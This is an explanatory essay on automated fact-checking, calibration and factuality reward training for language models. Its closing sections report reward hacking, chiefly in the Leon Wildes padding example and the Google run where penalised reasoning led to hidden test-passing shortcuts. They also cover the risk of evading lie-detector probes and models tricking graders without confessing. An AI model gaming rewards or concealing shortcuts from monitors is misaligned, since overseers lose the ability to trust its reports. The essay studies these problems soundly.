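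A larger comparison suggests the disagreement is milder. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The ratings were identical for 69.6%. Most of the remaining 228 differences came from different rating scales, small variations between the claims, or a difference in focus. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "False", while PolitiFact rated nearly the same claim "Mostly False" because the budgets for their offices had gone up. After allowing for such differences, Lee and colleagues found one real contradiction. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found a similar pattern in checks of Donald Trump's statements. *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but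 almost completely on whether it was true.

This is reassuring about ordinary falsehoods but less informative about contested claims. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look false, and PolitiFact rated only 11% of the claims it checked as true or mostly true. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2015 study of harder subjects, in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

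The last step from evidence to verdict is hard to write down. Some of the fact-checkers interviewed in *Show Me the Work* (2025) attributed this step to instinct, though they pointed to evidence when pressed. Several organisations have replaced one-word ratings with verdicts of a sentence or more, which take longer to read but leave room to mention the lung patients.

Crowds may be able to do some of the work of professional fact-checkers. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate the headlines and opening sentences of 207 articles. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group matched the ratings of professional fact-checkers about as closely as the professionals' ratings matched one another. Crowds could matter more as professional fact-checkers become scarcer. Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted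 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from 464 in 2024.

### What a calibrated answer looks like

A model that writes its own answer can qualify a claim, as those longer verdicts do. If asked whether face masks cause hypoxia, it could reply that they do not in healthy people, but that people with lung disease should ask a doctor before wearing an N-95 for long periods. This answer leaves little to dispute because it separates the two groups.

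Questions about the minimum wage are harder. A good answer might explain that the effect depends on the size of the increase and how it compares with local wages, that economists disagree about how to interpret the evidence on moderate increases, and which part of the disagreement is about values. It could also give the view the model rates as more likely and the model's confidence in it.

It is tempting to train a model to do this with the methods that worked for dates and quiz questions. But a developer can check a model's calibration only if someone marks its claims as right or wrong. With contested claims, this can go wrong in several ways:

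- **Nobody knows the answer yet.** The virus behind COVID-19 came from somewhere, so "there is a 30% chance that it came from a laboratory" is a meaningful estimate. But no one can mark it until the evidence settles the matter, which may never happen.
- **The claim is too vague to mark.** Xu's trial included a separate reading of the 20 claims without their evidence. Nine had no definite condition for being true, mostly because they gave no date or relied on a word such as "secure" or "unfair".
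- **The claim is partly about values.** No further study could show that the minimum wage ought to be higher, though studies could show what would happen if it were.

A developer could use expert opinion as the answer key. Suppose 60% of a panel of economists accept a claim, and the developer marks each of the model's answers by asking one of them at random. If the model reports confidence q, its expected Brier penalty is

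0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.6. The model has then learned what share of the panel agrees. That is worth knowing, but it is not the probability that the claim is true, and if the whole panel makes the same mistake, the model will learn to repeat it with 100% confidence.

### False balance and empty hedging

The easiest way to avoid being wrong about a contested question is to say nothing definite. "Experts disagree, and there are good arguments on both sides" will rarely be penalized as false, even when the evidence has settled the question. Checking each claim separately won't prevent this either, because "Some doctors believe that masks cause hypoxia" counts as supported if the checker can find two such doctors.

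Xu's results suggest that a well-meant instruction can easily produce this kind of false balance. When told to list the evidence on both sides, GPT-5.6 Terra called one-sided evidence conflicting 20% of the time, up from 9% without the instruction.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls for reticence where reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and for plain statements where the evidence is clear, as it is for the shape of the Earth. This distinction is sensible, but someone still has to decide which category each question belongs in, and people who disagree about a question often also disagree about whether it is settled.

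Developers can measure even-handedness without settling a contested claim, by comparing how a model treats opposing sides. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from a test that pairs requests from opposite political viewpoints, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and compares the quality of the replies. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides alike in 95% of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. A Claude model graded the replies, though it scored Gemini above Claude. A model could score well by being equally vague or equally wrong on both sides, which is why Anthropic also counted refusals.

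Wilde and colleagues test neutrality, accuracy and source quality using 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards, and the researchers chose panels with a range of outlooks so that no single faction would decide what counts as neutral. The four leading models each failed in different ways across the three measures, so a good neutrality score does not show that a model's facts or sources are sound.

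### Who decides?

When a newspaper's fact-checkers are wrong about a contested claim, other people can still make it. A platform or a government has more power to stop them, and three cases show what happens when that power is used.

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods it removed. On 26 May it stopped removing the claim, citing the continuing investigations into the virus's origin. Facebook was moderating people's posts rather than a chatbot's answers, but it was still blocking output based on a list of known falsehoods.

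Facebook treated an open question about the virus's origin as settled. A "not enough evidence" label would have been better in February as well as in May, and would have left people free to argue about the evidence. In Facebook's defense, it took expert advice during an emergency, and the same list covered dangerous falsehoods about vaccines. "Man-made" is also a narrower claim than "escaped from a laboratory", since a natural virus can escape from a laboratory too. The question of a laboratory origin is still open. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one, while other American agencies had leaned the other way.

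The draft rules for chatbots that China's internet regulator published in April 2023 required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. No developer could have guaranteed that, and the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, instead require effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. This duty to try is closer to the negligence standard in *Truthful AI* than to a ban on error. The measures also use both approaches compared here, since a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, and then correct the problem by means such as further training the model.

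The softer wording on accuracy is a concession to how the technology works, but China's rules still prohibit false and harmful information and require content to uphold "core socialist values". The state both sets those values and enforces the rules, so a company has good reason to prefer the official answer to a calibrated one when a claim is politically contested. China has since added other requirements, including one from September 2025 to label AI-generated content.

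In the United States, an executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026.

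The order's clause on uncertainty describes well how a model should handle a contested claim. A government is also entitled to specify what it buys, and the order does not forbid companies from selling other models to the public. Critics object to the rest of the text, which names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The order thus takes a side in a political dispute while requiring models to be neutral. It may also affect the public, because a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model may give everyone the one that federal officials will accept.

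## What does each approach do with new claims?

The evidence on a contested claim exists but points both ways. With a new claim, the evidence that a checker or a model has predates whatever the claim is about. This can happen in three ways:

- **An event after the training data ends.** If a minister resigned last night, the model's training text doesn't mention it, and the checker's documents may not either.
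- **A fact that has changed.** Older pages still give the previous figure, so a checker may find evidence against the right answer.
- **A discovery that contradicts the literature.** Most of what experts have written points the other way, often for good reasons.

### Missing evidence is not refutation

Suppose a chatbot with web search reports a minister's resignation, and a checker compares the report with documents from the day before. The documents neither confirm nor contradict it. A checker that can only label claims "supported" or "unsupported" has to call this one unsupported, and an operator who deletes unsupported claims will delete true news.

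*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, March 2026) uses a third label, "insufficient", to separate claims the evidence doesn't mention from claims it contradicts. For the study, GPT-5 mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A smaller model then extracted up to ten claims per article and compared each with evidence. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it labeled 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient.

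A two-label checker would have labeled nearly 32% of these claims unsupported, which a reader could easily take to mean false. Without the insufficient claims, about 98% were supported, which gives the opposite impression. Neither figure shows how many of the insufficient claims are true. Some may have support elsewhere in Wikipedia, because the checker used only the article about the subject.

A human annotator reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 with each label, and found only 24 refuted claims among them. The checker therefore mislabelled at least nine of the 33 claims it marked "refuted", even though it could have chosen "insufficient".

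Missing evidence can still count against a claim. How much it counts depends on how likely the evidence would be to turn up if the claim were true. Suppose a checker starts at 50%, and that it never finds support for a false claim. If it would find support for 95% of true claims of this kind, finding nothing lowers the probability to

0.05 / (0.05 + 1) ≈ 5%.

That is why AVeriTeC's annotators could mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted without finding a denial. For last night's resignation, the checker's documents might cover only 10% of true claims, and finding nothing lowers the probability to

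0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%.

"Insufficient" is then the right verdict, but CoVer returns "refuted" whenever the evidence is insufficient, so it would reject the claim about the resignation just as firmly as the claim that Shakira is Canadian.

A model without web search should abstain on questions about the resignation, and a reward for abstaining can encourage that. But the model first has to recognise that the question is about something recent, and "Who is the housing minister?" is worded the same before and after a resignation.

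### When training and evidence disagree

Most checkers are themselves language models, so they may have learned something in training that conflicts with the evidence they are given. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, June 2026) tested how seven models handle such conflicts.

The researchers first asked each model to judge a claim repeatedly without giving it any evidence. If its verdicts were all the same, they counted the model as confident. They then gave it accurate evidence on claims it had got wrong, and false evidence on claims it had got right. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence by swapping names in the real evidence or changing its meaning. The table covers only claims on which the model was confident.

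| Model | Wrong verdicts corrected by accurate evidence | Right verdicts lost to false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 70% |

Of the seven models, only DeepSeek-V3 was clearly more likely to accept a correction than to fall for a falsehood. It corrected 67% of its wrong verdicts when it had been unsure and 41% when it had been confident. The comparison may be a little unfair to the models, because GPT-4o made the false evidence by altering accurate evidence, sometimes to contradict it outright, while misleading evidence from a real search is often less direct. All seven models are also well behind the best ones now available.

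Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's list of current events for 2024 and 2025. Each concerned something that happened after the models' training data ended, and the researchers kept only claims that the models wrongly rejected when given no evidence.

When given accurate evidence, the models generally accepted missing or updated information more readily than they corrected confident mistakes. That is encouraging for a checker with up-to-date sources, but every claim in this part of the test was true and came with accurate evidence, so a checker that approved everything would have got a perfect score. A model that readily accepts new information may also accept a fabricated report about last night, because it is as new to the model as a real one.

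### Facts that have changed

A changed fact is harder to notice than a new event because the old answer is still easy to find. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Tech Brew (2025), the assistants often gave outdated information and had trouble keeping up with new European leaders and the new pope.

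Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun testing chatbots every day on questions of this kind. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's staff annotated by hand several leading chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on five criteria, including whether the information was current and whether a chatbot gave the same answer over time.

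Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Others applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it, and one model's answer became incoherent. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but asking them daily can reveal inconsistencies that a single test would miss.

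Asylum support also shows how an official source can mislead a checker. Since June 2025, asylum seekers in accommodation that provides meals have received £9.95 a week. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (September 2026) found that Stirling Council's website had still been giving the old rate of £8.86. A checker that relied on the council's page would have approved £8.86 and flagged £9.95.

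Preferring recently edited pages would not reliably prevent this, because a council can edit a page and leave an old figure on it. The checker has to determine when the figure applied, which usually means finding the body that sets the rate. The man on housing benefit has the same problem if his council's website still gives 1 April after the ministry has moved the date.

Changed facts also undermine calibration. Suppose a model knows 95% of benefit rates when its training ends and has learned to state 95% confidence in them. If 30% of the rates change over the next year, its accuracy falls to about

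0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 67%,

but its stated confidence is still 95%. Honesty training did not fail here, since the confidence was right when the developer measured it. To stay calibrated, the model would have to lower its confidence as time passes, and do so faster for benefit rates than for the boiling point of water. It could also look up the current rate.

### Before and after a fact check exists

Chatbots have less to look up when news is breaking. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about viral claims just before it published its own fact checks, and again afterwards. It tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. Several models often made the same error, and Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so the count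 cannot be turned into an error rate.

Grok was involved in 23 of the 33 earlier errors, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. Most of the errors involved pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for real footage of Israel's missile defences. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

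Publishing fact checks often improved the models' answers. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair window then got it right, and several answers cited the fact checks. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated, and two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission. Grok had invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. It withdrew the quotation after the fact check appeared, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

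Google objected that the test used old models through a developer channel, and said its chatbot's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI also pointed out that the test did not use the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the images. These criticisms are fair, especially since the test relied mostly on pictures. But Google ran its own test after Full Fact contacted it, when fact checks were already online for many of the claims, so its result doesn't show how the website would have done when the claims were new.

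Models check claims much better when they are given a finished fact check. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports an experiment that tested models on claims PolitiFact had investigated. The measure was macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model does well on every possible verdict. The best set-up scored 0.27 without help and 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Since those articles had already settled the claims, the higher score mostly shows that models can use a published answer.

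Before such an answer exists, the best reply is often that nobody has confirmed the claim. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counts that kind of reply as a failure in its regular chatbot tests. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, it found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims 28% of the time, debunked them 60% of the time and gave no answer 12% of the time. It reported a "fail rate" of 40%, counting non-answers the same as repeated falsehoods.

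Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers in NewsGuard's tests doubled in a year. During that year, developers gave the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes usually make a chatbot more useful, but they also let it repeat whatever is online in the first hours of a news story, when reliable reports are scarce. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate was still above 28% in January 2026, though that test used only ten false claims.

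Chatbots did better in a test that NPR, the American radio network, ran with NewsGuard in August 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Timing may partly explain the chatbots' better result, since state propaganda often circulates long enough for someone to publish a rebuttal.

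### A true claim that the literature opposed

The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Much of theoretical computer science relied on this conjecture. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any combination of values meets every condition.

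Trying all the combinations takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis held that every method would need at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems, for some fixed number c greater than 0. Adding a fixed number of variables would therefore always double the work. Nobody had proved this, but many papers used it as an assumption to show that other problems were hard.

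OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that it came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). One of its internal Claude models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, the number of variables.

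A checker given the claim "3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time" and everything published up to September would have found many papers describing the opposite as widely believed, and would probably have favored "refuted". The correct verdict on that evidence was "insufficient", because the papers contained only a conjecture, not a proof. A careful checker could have noticed this, but it would still have had no grounds for passing the claim.

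The older papers can still mislead a checker. A theorem of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, this problem needs exponential time" is still valid, but a checker that splits the sentence and loses the condition is left with an unconditional claim that many respectable papers seem to support.

A well-calibrated model asked in September, without the proof, would also have given the true claim low odds, perhaps 2%. That estimate would still have been honest and well calibrated, because a few of the claims that deserve 2% odds turn out to be true. How the model responds to new evidence matters next.

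Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Suppose an unchecked manuscript announcing a famous result is only twice as likely to appear if the result is true as if it is false, because flawed proofs of famous results are common. The odds become 2 to 49, or about 4%. If a proof that passes a machine check is 10,000 times as likely to appear when the result is true, the odds become 10,000 to 49, or about 99.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a model could reasonably dismiss the first announcement and accept the second.

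### Checking the derivation instead

Earlier that month, on 6 October, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

A checker that compares claims with the literature could not have picked out those three. New results don't appear in earlier papers, so the checker would naturally have marked all 722 manuscripts "insufficient". Finding a sign error requires following the derivation line by line.

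A proof assistant checks proofs of new claims automatically. In Lean, the one OpenAI used for 3-SAT, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It doesn't consult the literature, so it accepts a valid proof even if every expert doubted the theorem. If a step depends on a wrong sign, the program rejects it.

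This kind of check needs a complete formal proof. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts, or roughly 325 papers, came with code for one, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). People have to check the arguments in the other 400 or so by reading them, or formalise them later. Lean lets authors mark steps as unproved or add new axioms, so a reader also has to confirm that the finished proof relies on neither.

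The formal theorem must also mean the same as the claim in words. Suppose the definition of a "step" allowed a computer to examine any number of combinations at once. Lean could then verify a very fast algorithm for 3-SAT that no real computer could run. The proof would be correct, but it would not prove the original claim. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

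Running the new algorithm on sample problems could not replace the proof, because the hypothesis was about the hardest problems of every size. The algorithm might be fast on all the samples and still be slow on a harder problem.

Most claims that people bring to a chatbot have no such proof. No set of axioms implies that the ministry chose 1 July, that asylum seekers receive £9.95 or that a photograph shows a real aeroplane window. A system that applies formal rules, such as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, can work out what follows from the ministry's notice, but someone has to supply the right notice.

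New medical findings are also hard to verify automatically. If a new trial finds that a drug long considered safe harms the fetus, software can recalculate the statistics from the raw data, but it cannot establish that the patients took the drug or that the doctors recorded the births correctly. Repeating the trial may take years. Until then, a checker that counts papers will still rate the drug as safe, because the older studies outnumber the new one. A model with access to the new trial can report its result and say that earlier studies found no harm and that nobody has repeated the trial yet.

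## What happens when a checker's verdict is used to train the model?

Penalties for wrong guesses need an answer key. No key exists for a biography or a full page on the new housing benefit rules, since good answers can differ widely and each makes dozens of claims. People can check such answers, but slowly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one biography of a well-known person, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Automated checkers are much cheaper, so developers have started to use their verdicts as the reward in honesty training. The training repeats a loop:

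1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A language model splits each answer into claims.
3. The checker labels each claim as supported or not.
4. Software turns the labels into a score, such as the share of claims that are supported.
5. The training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

The checker works only during training, so users of the finished model don't have to wait for it.

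### Early factuality fine-tuning

Tian and colleagues had a small Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They paired the responses to each prompt, so the ten biographies of one person made 45 pairs. In each pair, the response with the higher score counted as the better one, and the training algorithm raised its probability relative to the other.

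"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" tested two ways of scoring a model's text for training. One score was the share of claims that a checker found supported by Wikipedia. The other needed no evidence. A language model turned each claim into a question, a small Llama model answered it 20 times, and the score was the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. Compared with the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human preferences, the training cut the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions. Only the Wikipedia score produced both more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones.

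Like semantic entropy, the score without evidence can miss errors that a model makes consistently. It can also give credit to a claim that the model contradicts. If an answer gives "1 April" and the model then replies "1 July" 18 times out of 20, the "1 April" claim still scores 0.9.

*FLAME* (2024) used a similar checker, which compared each claim with ten retrieved passages. But it applied the factuality score only to requests that call for facts, so a request for a poem would not be affected.

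### Better scores without better answers

The chatbot's answer about housing benefit made four claims, and the ministry's notice supported two of them, the €400 limit and the fact that it applies to single people. Its score is therefore 50%. The model could reach 100% in any of these ways:

- It could drop the claim about couples and change the date to 1 July.
- It could drop the claim about couples and write that the change takes effect "this year".
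- It could drop both the claim about couples and the date.

Only the first tells the man what he asked, and it is the only one that requires the model to know the date.

Suppose an answer has T claims, of which F are supported, and the model could add another with probability p of being supported. The expected share of supported claims would then be (F + p)/(T + 1), which is higher than F/T only if p is higher than F/T. Adding an uncertain claim to an answer with a perfect score therefore lowers its expected score. But if half the claims in an answer are unsupported, adding a guess with a 51% chance of being supported raises the expected score. The reward thus discourages guessing in the best answers and encourages it in the worst, whereas a fixed penalty for wrong answers sets the same threshold everywhere.

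Errors in the checker cause a different problem. Suppose its evidence is the newspaper with the misprint, and the model answers "1 April" five times and "1 July" three times. The checker gives the five wrong answers 1 point each and the three right ones 0. The average is 0.625, so the algorithm reinforces "1 April" and suppresses "1 July". Repeated training could leave the model giving the wrong date every time.

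Random errors in a checker's verdicts would do less harm than systematic ones. The decision models in GauntletScore pass 89% of supported claims and catch 67% of unsupported ones. If their mistakes were random and each passed claim earned one point, a supported claim would earn 0.89 points on average and an unsupported one 0.33, so training would still favour the supported claim.

However, checkers tend to miss particular kinds of error, and training leaves those errors in place. Suppose a model makes 100 unsupported claims and the checker catches 67. If training removes nine-tenths of the kinds the checker catches and none of the kinds it misses, about 40 unsupported claims remain. That is a 60% reduction, but it looks like 90% when measured by the checker, because the number of claims it catches falls from 67 to 7. The checker now catches only about 17% of the model's unsupported claims,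 so an operator who installs it at the output layer will get much less from it than its benchmark score suggests.

### Rewarding relevance and detail

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a checker to score the model's new answers throughout training. Their checker, a version of VeriScore, searches Google for evidence on each claim. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and they cut this to under five seconds by running many steps at once.

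In early experiments, the model learned to exploit a loophole by giving accurate, detailed answers that barely addressed the question. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Their reward therefore has three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μR.

The first term is close to the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The third rewards relevance, with R equal to 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

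Adding 1 to T weakens the incentive to give very short answers. Two supported claims out of two score 0.67 on the first part, and three out of three score 0.75. Adding a third claim to two supported ones therefore raises the expected score if the new claim has more than a 67% chance of being supported. If the score were simply the share of claims supported, the third claim would lower the expected score unless it was certain to be supported.

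Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
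| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding support alone cut the average answer from about 46 claims to 40. The model made fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones, but some of the supported claims were beside the point, and GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding a reward for detail made the padding worse. By the checker's measures, the resulting model was the most accurate of all and gave more supported claims than most of the others, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers least often, so the checker's scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

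Chen and colleagues chose to reward their main model for support and relevance. This halved the number of unsupported claims, though about 11 per answer remained. Training on fixed pairs, much as Tian and colleagues had done, raised the share of supported claims almost as much, to 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred those answers only 37.8% of the time. The comparison does not show that continuous training is better, because the scores used to make the pairs did not include relevance.

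The checker that measured the final results used different models from the training checker but followed the same method, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They did not have people check the results, which they estimated would cost about $4 per answer.

Other researchers have tried similar safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supplements a factual checklist with rewards for general quality and correct format and a penalty for excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) has a language model check every sentence of the trained model's reasoning against evidence, and combines the result with a reward for a correct final answer. The combined reward gives the trained model more to learn from than a single right-or-wrong mark, but it works only for questions with a known answer.

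### Rewards from inside the model

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) points out that most of these methods need outside knowledge to detect errors, and that searching for it is expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used probes instead. They trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

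A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first searched the web and labeled the claims in Gemma's long answers. Small probes were then fitted to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. One probe finds the claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, software prompts Gemma, in a separate conversation, to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the original Gemma scores whether the reply is readable and on topic. The reward is the product of these scores, so an unreadable correction earns little even if it is accurate.

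Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction did not come from a change in how the model answers by default:

- **10 percentage points** came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers.
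- **35 points** came from inserting corrections and retractions while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- **13 points** came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

About five-sixths of the gain required the probes to keep running after training, as a kind of checker that works during the answer rather than after it. A benefits office that rented only the trained model, without the probes, would get the remaining 10 points. The untrained model with the same probes and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of about 31%.

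That smaller improvement does seem real. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply learned to say less. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time, which suggests that the general quality of the answers had not changed either.

With corrections inserted during the answer, the probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were right. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so if it was consistently wrong about some subject, the test would not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues did audit samples by hand.

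### Honesty or concealment?

Research on training with lie detectors raises the concern that a model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues had their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model being trained. That model could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. The probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations, which suggests it had not learned to hide anything from them. Prasad and colleagues warn that longer training might change this. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also keeps its internal scoring program frozen during training.

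A case at Google shows how concealment can develop by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. In October 2026 Google described a training run that penalized shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The penalty had accidentally covered the written reasoning as well.

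Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), found that open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, measured by how often related terms appeared. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

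Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, the model would have taken 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen apparent success while the number of hidden shortcuts quadrupled.

The run was small, and Google did not release any model from it. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

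This evidence concerns the disclosure of shortcuts rather than factual claims, but honesty training could go wrong in a similar way. A model might write in its reasoning that it has no information about the date and will guess 1 April. If a checker penalised the reasoning as well as the answer, the model could avoid part of the penalty by guessing without admitting it. A checker that scores only the final answer doesn't create that incentive, though errors it misses still go unpenalised.

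### Rewarding the admission

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of the opposite incentive. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second text, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission.

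In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

A confession judge can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. If the model then denies having cheated, it might also fool the confession judge half the time. If it instead admits the trick and points to the line of code, the judge can easily verify the confession.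 Confessing honestly earns more reward on average if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

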